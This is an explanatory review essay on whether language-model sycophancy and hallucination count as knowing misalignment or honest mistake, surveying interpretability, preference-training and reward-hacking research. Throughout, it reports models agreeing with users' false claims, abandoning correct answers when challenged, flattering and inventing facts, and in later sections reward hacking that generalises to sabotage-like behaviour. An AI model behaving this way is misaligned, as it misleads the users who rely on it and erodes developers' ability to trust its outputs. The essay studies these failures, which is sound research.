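# Sycophancy and Confabulation: Misalignment or Mistake When "Knowingly" Is the Test?

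## Agreeing with a user's wrong fact

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes agree with users who are wrong or praise work that doesn't deserve it, which researchers call sycophancy. They also state invented details as fact, which researchers call confabulation or, more often, hallucination. Google DeepMind offers a rule for filing harms like these in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Under this knowledge-based criterion, a harm is misalignment if the AI knowingly caused it against the developer's intent, and a mistake if the AI did not know.

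How the criterion applies depends on what counts as knowing. DeepMind's fuller definition supports a broad reading, on which the AI "knows" any cause of its output that lies in the model or its training. A narrow reading requires that the model itself represented the claim as false, or the harm as unwanted, when it produced the output.

A language model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra. When a user in a fresh conversation says they believe it is Sydney and asks whether they are correct, some models sometimes agree. The fact is easy to check, it is hard to imagine a developer wanting the model to agree, and the model's reply to the neutral question shows that it could produce the right answer. This makes the exchange an unusually clean test of the knowledge-based criterion. The broad reading leaves little to investigate, because whatever produced the "yes" lies in the model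 or its training. The narrow reading requires that the model itself represented the claim about Sydney as false, or the harm as unwanted, when it agreed.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) distinguishes two explanations. In "blind agreement", the model has learned to please the user and does not distinguish false claims from true ones. In "registered-but-overridden" agreement, the network responds to the user's claim as it does to any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway. On the narrow reading, blind agreement is a mistake, while the overridden case could count as misalignment.

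A model may answer "Canberra" when asked neutrally for Australia's capital, yet agree with a user who says it is Sydney. The neutral answer doesn't show whether the model knew the user was wrong or made a mistake. The model uses the same weights in both conversations, but it has no memory of one in the other and computes each answer from the text it is given. So answering "Canberra" in one doesn't establish that anything in the other computation amounted to "not Sydney." This is why researchers are interested in examining the model's internals.

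### Heads that respond to false claims

All the models in this section are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones and add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes its next word from that vector. Pandey looked for the heads whose output changes most when a claim is false.

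The raw material was 400 items from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, each item with a right and a wrong answer. Half went into a sycophancy template, in which a user states an answer and asks whether it is correct. The other half, with different facts, went into a bare true-or-false template with no user opinion. For every head Pandey averaged the output over the wrong-answer prompts, did the same for the right-answer prompts, and measured the length of the difference:

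$$w = \lVert W_O(\bar{v}^{+} - \bar{v}^{-}) \rVert$$

Here $\bar{v}^{+}$ and $\bar{v}^{-}$ are the head's average value vectors in the two conditions, and $W_O$ is the matrix through which the head writes to the residual stream. In a model with $N$ heads, the top $\sqrt{N}$ (rounded up) from each template make two lists, and the result is the number of heads on both lists, which would be about one by chance.

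Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 208 heads, so each list holds 15, and 13 heads are on both. The twelve open-weight models come from five developers and range from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The share of heads on both lists ranges from 40% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87% for Gemma, with a median of 67%. On seven models, Pandey added a condition in which the model is instructed in the prompt to lie, and between 25% and 74% of the heads on that list are also on the sycophancy list.

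Some of this overlap comes from judging statements of any kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, a film-review task shared 24 of the top 100 internal features with the sycophancy task, against 41 for the true-or-false task. But on Gemma, a comparison task that involved judging correctness kept 13 of the 15 heads, while a version without that judgement kept only 5. Pandey accepts that the circuit evaluates statements in general, with an emphasis on factual correctness. Agreement on matters of opinion uses many of the same heads, but they write in a direction nearly at right angles to the factual one. The results therefore do not carry over to flattery of the kind that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

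This rules out blind agreement in its strict form. The networks handle a user's false claim differently from a true one, largely with the components they use on false statements elsewhere. But the sycophancy list compares users who are wrong with users who are right, not replies that give in with replies that hold firm. The averages cover all the wrong-answer prompts, and in the silencing test described next, Gemma-2-2B agreed with the user on only 28% of such prompts. A strong signal on the rest could produce the whole ranking with little or no signal on the 28%.

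### What silencing the heads proves

Pandey then set the output of Gemma-2-2B's shared heads to zero and ran the prompts again. Agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false task went only from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that when these models agree with a wrong user, "they register the error and agree anyway".

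The silencing test supports the claim that the heads kept the model from agreeing on prompts where the intact model did not agree, since it agreed once they were silenced. The test doesn't show why the model agreed on the other 28% of prompts with its heads intact. Perhaps the heads responded to the falsehood on those prompts and other components outweighed them, which is the overridden account. Or the heads may have responded weakly or not at all, so that the model behaved much as it does when they are silenced, which is blind agreement. Silencing produces agreement by removing the signal, so if it resembles either explanation, it resembles blind agreement.

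The second possibility matters in practice because Gemma-2-2B's accuracy is 69% on a true-or-false task, where guessing earns 50%. If the model guesses whenever it does not know, it knows roughly 38% of the items. Pandey's method, as described, does not first discard the questions the model cannot answer, so some of the 28% are probably cases in which the model did not know the answer and the user offered one, unlike the Canberra case.

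Reading the attention heads on the agreeing replies alone, and only for facts the model gets right when asked neutrally, would settle whether the model knows the user is wrong when it agrees. The closest test in the paper uses the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at each layer, as if the network stopped there. Pandey split the runs into those that ended in agreement and those that did not, and tracked the gap between the groups across layers. The gap peaked in the middle of the network, at 127% above its final value in Gemma-2-2B and 89% above in Mistral-7B. Pandey interprets the later shrinkage as a sign that later layers override a correct judgement. But the gap could also open because the runs that resisted the user strongly favoured the right answer, even if the agreeing runs never did. In Llama-3.1-70B the gap has no mid-network peak and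 grows until the last layer.

The explanation that a small set of heads resists the user fits Gemma-2-2B best. Qwen3-8B agreed with the wrong user every time, and silencing its shared heads *lowered* agreement by 61 points, the reverse of the effect in Gemma. Its true-or-false accuracy was 50% before and after, so the test measured no knowledge that the intervention could have left intact. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of the shared heads with their average changed agreement by 3.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in large networks. Deleting the whole "user is wrong" direction from the residual stream did raise agreement, by 10.5 points in that model and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B, so the direction has a causal effect at several model sizes.

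Two earlier groups, working with models of three to four billion parameters, had found little in common between sycophancy and truth. According to Pandey, Ying and colleagues trained truth probes, small classifiers that read one property from a model's activations, and found that they scored only 0.59 to 0.62 on sycophancy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Genadi and colleagues reported limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth in the activations. Pandey's explanation is that an ordinary probe also learns whatever is peculiar to its training task, while a direction built by subtracting averages keeps what the tasks share. Probes that Pandey trained on sycophancy scored 0.83 to 0.85 at detecting false statements in three models, but 0.61 in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is within the range Ying and colleagues found. Pandey says a working monitor needs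 a score of about 0.9.

The paper's title makes a stronger claim about whether the models knew than its method section does. There, Pandey uses "lying" to mean a measurable difference between true and false assertions, and explicitly makes no claim about "phenomenal knowing or intent". That definition is narrower than what "knowingly" requires.

### When training changes the answer and leaves the heads

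The better evidence for the overridden account comes from comparing models before and after further training. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B and differs only in its later training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. The number of shared heads changed little, from 57 of 72 to 51 of 72, and deleting the "user is wrong" direction raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one. The training that turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr-7B instead increased sycophancy 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the two head rankings barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848.

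Pandey also deliberately trained models to be less sycophantic, using direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of replies and pushes it towards the better one. The 1,000 pairs included users who were right and users who were wrong, so the model could not succeed by always disagreeing. A sham run used the same prompts with the preferences shuffled. Sycophancy dropped from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. (Gemma's baseline in the silencing test had been only 28%, so the baseline depends a good deal on the questions.) A sycophancy probe's score on false statements barely moved, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Both changes were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance, but Gemma's stable score is weaker evidence because it was poor to begin with.

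Pandey describes this as training that masks the circuit without removing it, and reasonably warns that prompts which reopen the path to agreement could bring the behaviour back. But "masks" is an odd word, since the heads in Gemma work against agreement and a developer should be glad to find them still there. Training apparently changed how much the output depends on them. The same internal signal can occur with an agreement rate of 39% or 3.5%, which matters for the narrow reading because it makes agreement a poor guide to whether a model registers the error. The older Llama's failures therefore look less like ignorance than they would from the raw rate alone. This too is an inference from averages, and it does not identify any single reply in which the signal was present but failed to prevent agreement.

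### Where the user's opinion enters

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, each with about seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test. When the prompt included a sentence in which the user said they believed one of the wrong options, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

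They then followed the preference through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer the logit lens gives a raw score $l$ for each of the four options, and they rescaled it so that the least favoured option gets 0 and the most favoured about 1:

$$s(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four raw scores at that layer. (Wang and colleagues also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Up to about layer 10, the scores look alike with and without the opinion. Around layers 16 to 19 they diverge, and the correct answer pulls ahead unless the opinion is present, in which case the user's answer does. Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, but they also write that with an opinion present the model "never establishes a strong preference for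 the correct answer". An override in Pandey's sense requires the model to have reached a verdict first. If the correct answer never formed on the Sydney prompt, the model had the means to produce "Canberra" and did not use them, which is different from producing it and then saying something else.

Their causal test adds less than it seems to, because they swapped internal states at layer 32, the last layer of Llama, where the state is already a nearly finished answer. Copying states from the neutral run into the opinion run cut sycophancy by 36%, and copying them the other way raised it to 47%.

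Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, came closer to the Canberra case because they screened their questions. From 2,476 science and medicine questions, they kept only those that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, answered correctly again after they swapped the options' letters or contents, and then got wrong once a user stated a wrong answer. Ignorance therefore can't explain the agreement they studied. They tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters and gave the most detail for Llama-3.1-8B.

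They transplanted activations from the neutral run, layer by layer, into the run with the opinion to see where the correct answer came back. As a control, they transplanted the same activations into a run where the options had only swapped letters, which changed the answer letter without any social pressure. In the control, the transplant had no effect before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the run with the opinion, it began to work at about layer 12. So several layers before the model retrieves an answer, the user's opinion has already reached the position where the model will write that answer, and the model then retrieves the wrong option.

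A small group of early heads carries the user's opinion. When Chen and colleagues trained probes on the output of these heads, the probes could detect the user's wrong answer but detected the correct one only weakly, if at all. The later heads that retrieve answers encoded the correct option in the neutral run and the user's option in the opinion run. Switching off the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy on neutral questions, although in Mistral and Gemma the signal was spread over more heads. Largely the same heads (eight of the top ten) were responsible when the questions were open-ended, when the opinion came in a second round of conversation, and when the user described the answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen.

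Silencing these heads lowers agreement, whereas silencing the different set that Pandey found in Gemma-2-2B raised it. Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's method, which contrasts correct with incorrect opinions, probably picked out heads that track truthfulness rather than the opinion. Both sets can exist in one network. A model could register somewhere that the user is wrong while the user's answer, arriving early, decides which option it retrieves. But this will remain a conjecture until someone measures the truth signal on Chen and colleagues' screened questions.

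The mechanism changes when the user offers no alternative and only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Just four of the top ten heads are the same. Several of the new ones strongly encode the original correct answer as the model abandons it, and Chen and colleagues infer that they suppress it. Of the results in this section, this looks most like knowledge at the time of the error, because the correct answer can be decoded from the run that goes wrong. But by then the model has already written its first answer into the conversation, and the screening guarantees that this answer was correct. A probe therefore cannot distinguish "the correct option" from "the option I gave before", and a head could encode the latter without representing whether it is true.

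Evidence also suggests that the same agreeable sentence can come from different internal states. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) ran 948 social-pressure situations through Gemma-2-9B under system prompts that induced warmth, approval-seeking or conflict-avoidance, along with a neutral baseline. A classifier given only the text of the replies identified the type with 57.8% accuracy. Probes on the model's activations separated the types perfectly from layer 14 onwards, the earliest layer they examined.

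The probes might have been reading the system prompt, so Jain and colleagues dropped the personas and let the situations alone supply the pressure. The probes still reached 96.7%. But the situations differ in wording too, and they allow that the separation may reflect regularities in the text rather than anything like a motive. Deleting the mode-specific directions also changed the output by less than 7%. The study gives good reason to distrust classifications made from transcripts alone. It does not directly help with the Sydney reply, because none of its types corresponds to the model having registered that the claim was false.

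### Whether the user's word counts as evidence

A person who hears a confident stranger say that Sydney is Australia's capital might become less sure that it is Canberra, and sometimes that doubt would be reasonable. A model that treats the user's statement as evidence may likewise come to believe, during the exchange, that Sydney is the more likely answer. If it then agreed with the user, it would be sincere but wrong, which on the narrow reading is a mistake even if the model would have answered Canberra a minute earlier.

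Wang and colleagues have the most relevant data. They had the user claim to be a novice, an intermediate or an authority on the subject, and the rate of agreement changed by no more than 4.4% in any model. The three levels of claimed expertise also produced nearly the same internal representation in Llama (cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.997). Somebody who weighed testimony would trust the authority over the novice. However, "I believe" drew on average 13.6% more agreement than a third-person version reporting what an expert believes. The content of the testimony is much the same in both versions, but in the first the model is talking to the person who holds the opinion. This pattern fits deference better than weighing evidence.

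This does not rule out the testimony account, though, because a listener who trusts everyone equally still believes what they hear. The opinion's early arrival in Chen and colleagues' tracing fits a gullible model as well as an obliging one, and in a multiple-choice test a stated answer resembles a hint. Continuing the conversation could help tell the two apart. If someone then asks where the federal parliament sits, a model that has come to treat Sydney as the capital should say Sydney, while a model that was only being agreeable should return to Canberra. The experiments described so far stop at the disputed answer.

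### When an internal signal counts as a belief

Philosophers have asked whether a signal that separates true from false amounts to the model *believing* something. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, begin with the objection that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. They answer that the objection confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth, at least in some domains, as a by-product.

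Herrmann and Levinstein explain why the usual ways of eliciting beliefs fail here. One can find out what a person believes by offering bets, or by paying for forecasts under a rule that makes honesty the best policy. A model receives no payment, and it is not clear that it would care about one. But researchers have complete access to the network's internals, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses when it decides what to output. This representation is belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy (it is right where one would expect the system to be right), coherence (it fits with the system's other representations, so that a claim and its negation get opposite verdicts), uniformity (it works across subjects) and use (it helps to produce the output).

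Pandey's signal does moderately well on this list. Its accuracy is respectable in three models, with probe scores in the low 0.80s, but poor in a fourth, at 0.61. Uniformity looks good within trivia, since the head rankings correlate at 0.99 with those from a second question set, but nobody has shown that the signal extends to other areas such as medical advice. Coherence is mostly untested, because the true-or-false statements all have the affirmative form "q is w", and Herrmann and Levinstein showed in earlier work that a well-known truth classifier failed as soon as the sentences contained a negation. The evidence on use is puzzling. Silencing the heads changes whether Gemma corrects a user, so its output uses them there. But silencing them doesn't change its true-or-false accuracy, so the output doesn't need them for the task in which a belief about the facts would seem to matter most.

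The requirement that a model use its truth signal is hard to satisfy, almost by construction, when the model agrees with a wrong fact. If the signal was present and the model agreed anyway, the signal did not settle that reply. Herrmann and Levinstein require only that the model use the signal in part, along with other information, so an outweighed signal can still count. If the signal had to settle the output, nobody could ever say what they know to be false. But a single reply doesn't show whether the signal was outweighed or unused. Telling the two apart takes an intervention like Pandey's, applied to the agreeing replies themselves, to see whether strengthening the signal restores the correction.

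Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can show whether a model knows a claim is false. They first object that a probe trained on true and false sentences may have learned a related concept, such as "widely believed by experts", because the two labels agree on nearly every training example. This is harmless for the claim that Canberra is Australia's capital, but it would matter for any claim on which experts are wrong or divided.

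Friedman and Duede's deeper objection concerns acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a claim is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer accepts her client's innocence for the length of a trial. Acceptances guide behaviour, occur across many subjects and are fairly consistent with one another, so a representation of acceptance could meet all four requirements. The only difference is that acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays stable across contexts. Friedman and Duede conclude that only behaviour observed over many contexts can tell them apart, and that current probes are too coarse.

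The objection could have two opposite consequences for the Sydney reply. If the model believes throughout that the capital is Canberra and accepts Sydney to keep the conversation pleasant, then it agreed knowingly. But Friedman and Duede also mention views on which belief is fragmented, so that one subject believes different things in different settings. On such a view, the model may believe the capital is Canberra when somebody asks neutrally but not when somebody says "I believe it's Sydney". The curves in Wang and colleagues look roughly like this. The neutral answer would then be evidence about a different setting, and the charge that the model agreed knowingly would fail.

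*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) borrows the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it, and tries to make that distinction measurable. An assistant trained to be agreeable might be playing someone who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital while its internal truth signal still marks the claim as false, or it might have realised the role, so that the signal marks the claim as true. Studies of sycophancy have not yet drawn this distinction for cases where a model agrees with a user's wrong fact.

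Behavioural tests look more promising than they did in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein judged behavioural evidence too thin to rely on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) infers a single hidden quantity from a model's outputs, interprets it as a degree of belief, and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions are good enough for highly capable models that Smolin and Wilder call the language of belief useful, and predictability generally rises with capability. This suggests that "did it believe otherwise?" may become a better-posed question as models improve, and that answers from models of two to nine billion parameters, the subjects of most mechanistic work, could be a poor guide to larger ones. Good predictions would not by themselves show what a model believed during a particular sycophantic reply.

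### False is not the same as unwanted

Suppose the strongest version of the overridden account is right, and on the Sydney prompt a belief-like signal marks the claim as false while the model says yes. The criterion covers harm that the AI knowingly caused *against the developer's intent*. Every signal discussed so far marks a claim as false, which is different from registering that the developer would not want the model to agree with it.

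The truth signal cannot show whether a reply is welcome, because developers often want false sentences, such as a villain's lies in a story or plausible wrong options for a quiz. In Pandey's instructed-lying condition, the prompt orders the model to assert a falsehood and the model complies, yet many of the heads that respond when a user is mistaken also respond here. If these heads respond whether or not anyone requested the falsehood, their activity carries little information about whether the reply is welcome.

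Evidence about the developer's wishes would have to come from a different experiment. Researchers could look for a direction in the model's activations that separates replies the developer's guidelines forbid from replies they permit, with truth held constant. They could then test whether that direction is active when the model agrees with a user who is wrong, and whether strengthening it stops the agreement. None of these sycophancy studies looked for such a direction.

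There is also some reason to expect that such a signal, if it exists, would be misleading. Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, can reward agreeing with the user, so a model may represent agreement as what its developer wants. It could then represent the claim about Sydney as false and "yes, you are correct" as the wanted answer in the same pass through the network. If the narrow reading requires only that the model represented the claim as false, that reply is misalignment. If it requires that the model represented the harm as unwanted, the reply is a mistake about what the developer wanted.

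## Approval-seeking learned from human ratings

Models that agree with wrong users presumably learned to do so in training, and preference training is the most commonly suspected cause. People compare two replies and choose the better one. Developers train a second network (a preference model, or reward model) to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant towards replies that this network scores highly. If the raters like agreement slightly more than they should, the assistant may develop a standing tendency to seek approval, which the developers didn't intend. That tendency could be another reason to call sycophancy misalignment, and it might then not matter whether the model registered in any one reply that Sydney was the wrong answer.

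### What the raters rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which had learned from human feedback. Adding "I wrote" or "I really dislike" to a request for comments on a poem, argument or maths solution changed how favourable the comments were, though the text was the same. When the researchers challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong guess from the user, even one followed by "but I'm really not sure", lowered accuracy by up to 27%. When the researchers credited famous poems to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the true author when asked.

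To test whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd-workers had marked the reply they preferred. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six points, and the raters also favoured truthful replies.

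Sharma and colleagues also tested persuasive falsehoods against corrections. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The sycophantic reply was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Claude 2's preference model ranked it above a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The model usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who had no internet access, also tended to choose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

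The 95% figure is close to a worst case, because one side had thousands of attempts and the other gave only a correction without detail. The crowd-workers were also not the people who held the misconceptions, so those who chose wrongly were misled rather than flattered.

More recent evidence on the ratings themselves is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three sets of human ratings and recorded whether agreement was warranted in each case. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, though, Chatbot Arena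 voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Some raters therefore reward flattery on some questions, depending on whom the developer asks and how.

### From a small bias to a strong habit

Can a bias of a few points produce a model that agrees most of the time? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the conditions. They start with the model before preference training, which gives each possible reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$. Training raises the expected reward $r$ but charges the model for moving away from its starting point. A number $\beta$ sets how cheap it is to move, so a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. The best distribution under this trade-off is

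$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, training multiplies each reply's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Next, take a prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the two groups' shares before training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ their average weights. The probability of agreeing then changes by

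$$\frac{p_1\, p_0\, (m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

so it rises exactly when the agreeing replies carry the larger average weight.

In the standard Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choices, the log-odds that a rater prefers one reply to another equal the difference between their rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices fit this model and the reward model learns them perfectly, agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, averaged over all comparisons between the two kinds, are positive. When agreement does earn more reward on average, light optimisation makes the language model more sycophantic.

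Suppose a model agrees with 10% of users who are wrong, and raters who compare an agreeing reply with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. The log-odds of that preference are $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, so agreement earns 0.41 more reward. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.41\beta} \approx 1.5^{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is how strongly training optimizes for reward. At $\beta = 10$, the odds rise from 1 to 9 by a factor of about 58, and the model agrees with 86.5% of wrong users. If raters choose the agreeing reply only 45% of the time, the same training lowers that rate to about 1.5%.

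| Optimisation strength $\beta$ | Agreement rate if raters choose agreement 60% of the time | Agreement rate if raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 1.5% |

The outcome also depends on how good the corrections are. If raters still prefer agreement to ordinary corrections 60% of the time, but one correction in ten is excellent and beats the agreeing reply 99% of the time, raters choose agreement in about 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds of choosing agreement are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.6 \approx -0.09$, so training makes the model agree less. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that a sycophantic reply usually lost to an explained correction but almost never to a bare one.

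Shapira and colleagues then tested real reward models. For each question with a false suggestion from the user, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates made the model more sycophantic, while on the rest it made the model less sycophantic. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but it correctly predicted the direction of the change in both groups.

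### How much preference training adds in practice

The theory shows that preference training can amplify sycophancy. Testing whether it does requires copies of a model saved after each stage of training, which few developers publish. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) used three small model families whose developers do (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) and ran three sycophancy benchmarks at every stage. Before preference training, a model learns to predict text (pretraining) and then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). After fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four.

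Human ratings may still have played a part earlier on. Yang and colleagues note that larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Any bias among the raters could have reached the small models through those examples.

The word "sycophancy" also covers behaviours with different origins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved copies of models from five lineages. Base models, which have had only pretraining, already move towards an answer when the prompt contains a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and they move further if the claim comes from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Abandoning an earlier answer because the user says "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" is largely absent from base models but present in every later copy.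 This behaviour does not come from preference training alone. In Tülu 3 it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

The clearest increase in sycophancy from preference training involved no human ratings of agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) challenged OLMo 3's correct answers to factual questions. The model gave in 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. In half of the main training data, the "preferred" reply always came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model from the same family, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the difference in quality. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to give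 in to a challenge. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%.

Blank and colleagues found no examples in the data of a model giving in to a user. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and filtering out suspicious ones had little effect unless it removed a large part of the dataset. The student apparently learned how the two teachers differed, including a difference that no single example shows. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage of OLMo 3, using a test with maths and medical questions and escalating arguments. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much preference training adds.

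### Whether the tendency spreads

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, and sycophancy is one form of it. If learning one form made a model more likely to use others, it would be harder to treat these behaviors as unconnected errors. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by training assistants on a sequence of tasks with increasing room for exploitation, from simple gaming of the task to manipulation of the reward itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes the study among results indicating that reward hacking can persist when the form of the exploit changes.

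Later work points the same way, with exceptions. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models that learned a large set of low-stakes hacks later found new ones and in some cases behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. The same paper describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which a model learned to hack coding tasks in a production training setting and then showed broader misalignment on some evaluations, including sabotage-like behaviour, though certain mitigations reduced these effects. But in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o and o3-mini models trained to hack coding tasks scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, although they became more deceptive on most of three narrower tests. Most of this evidence comes from models that hacked coding tasks, so it applies only indirectly to a model that has learned only to flatter.

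### Sycophancy as a direction in the network

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) looks for the tendency itself inside the network. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and builds on it. Researchers describe a trait, then write one prompt that brings it out and another that suppresses it. A second model grades the replies, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and clearly show the intended behaviour. They then subtract the average activations for the replies that suppress the trait from the average for those that show it. The result is a direction called the persona vector, and adding it to the activations while the model writes makes the trait stronger.

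Researchers have extracted vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, among other traits. Developers can use these vectors to monitor changes during fine-tuning and to filter out training data that would strengthen a trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call a persona a "behavioral disposition", which is close to what someone arguing for misalignment would need to establish. They found that a usable sycophancy vector formed within the first 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining, long before any rater had seen a reply, and that it still steered the finished assistant.

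These directions are limited evidence of a model's motives. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes hallucination as fabricating facts "in order to appear more knowledgeable, confident, or authoritative", which builds a motive into the definition. If the resulting vector is active when a model invents a citation in ordinary use, that case has something in common with the described behavior, but it doesn't follow that the model invented the citation to look knowledgeable.

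A vector may also miss much of the behaviour it is meant to represent. In OLMo 3, the sycophancy vector had less effect after preference training, yet Blank and colleagues found that the model gave in to challenges more than twice as often after that stage. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that removing a direction for giving in to pressure eliminates only about a quarter of the behaviour, and that models with fewer than seven billion parameters have no usable direction of this kind.

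### Why a tendency might be enough

A doctor who tells patients what they hope to hear may half-believe her own reassurance on a given day, but few people would call her wrong diagnoses honest mistakes, because they all err in the direction that pleases the patient. The argument about models is similar. Errors that come from missing information should not consistently favour the user, and they should stop when the model has the information. Sycophantic errors do favour the user, and they occur on questions that the model answers correctly without pressure. They come from a tendency that training produced and the developer did not want. On this view, the harm is misalignment even if nothing inside the network marked the claim as false when the model agreed.

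The dispositional argument is narrower than the broad reading because it covers only errors that come from a stable tendency to seek approval. The broad reading would also cover a wrong date that the model learned from a bad source in its training data, since training caused that error too.

There is good evidence that models are pulled toward sycophancy, but less that this pull is stable or aimed at approval. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 saved copies from 30 model lineages and recorded which questions each copy gave way to the user on. In most lineages, models gave way before post-training, but the particular questions kept changing until late in the process. For one Tülu 3 model, using the copy saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting where the final model would give way, while using a sibling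 trained from the same base removed only 19%. Each finished model seems to have its own pattern of weak spots, which doesn't fit neatly with sycophancy being a single trait.

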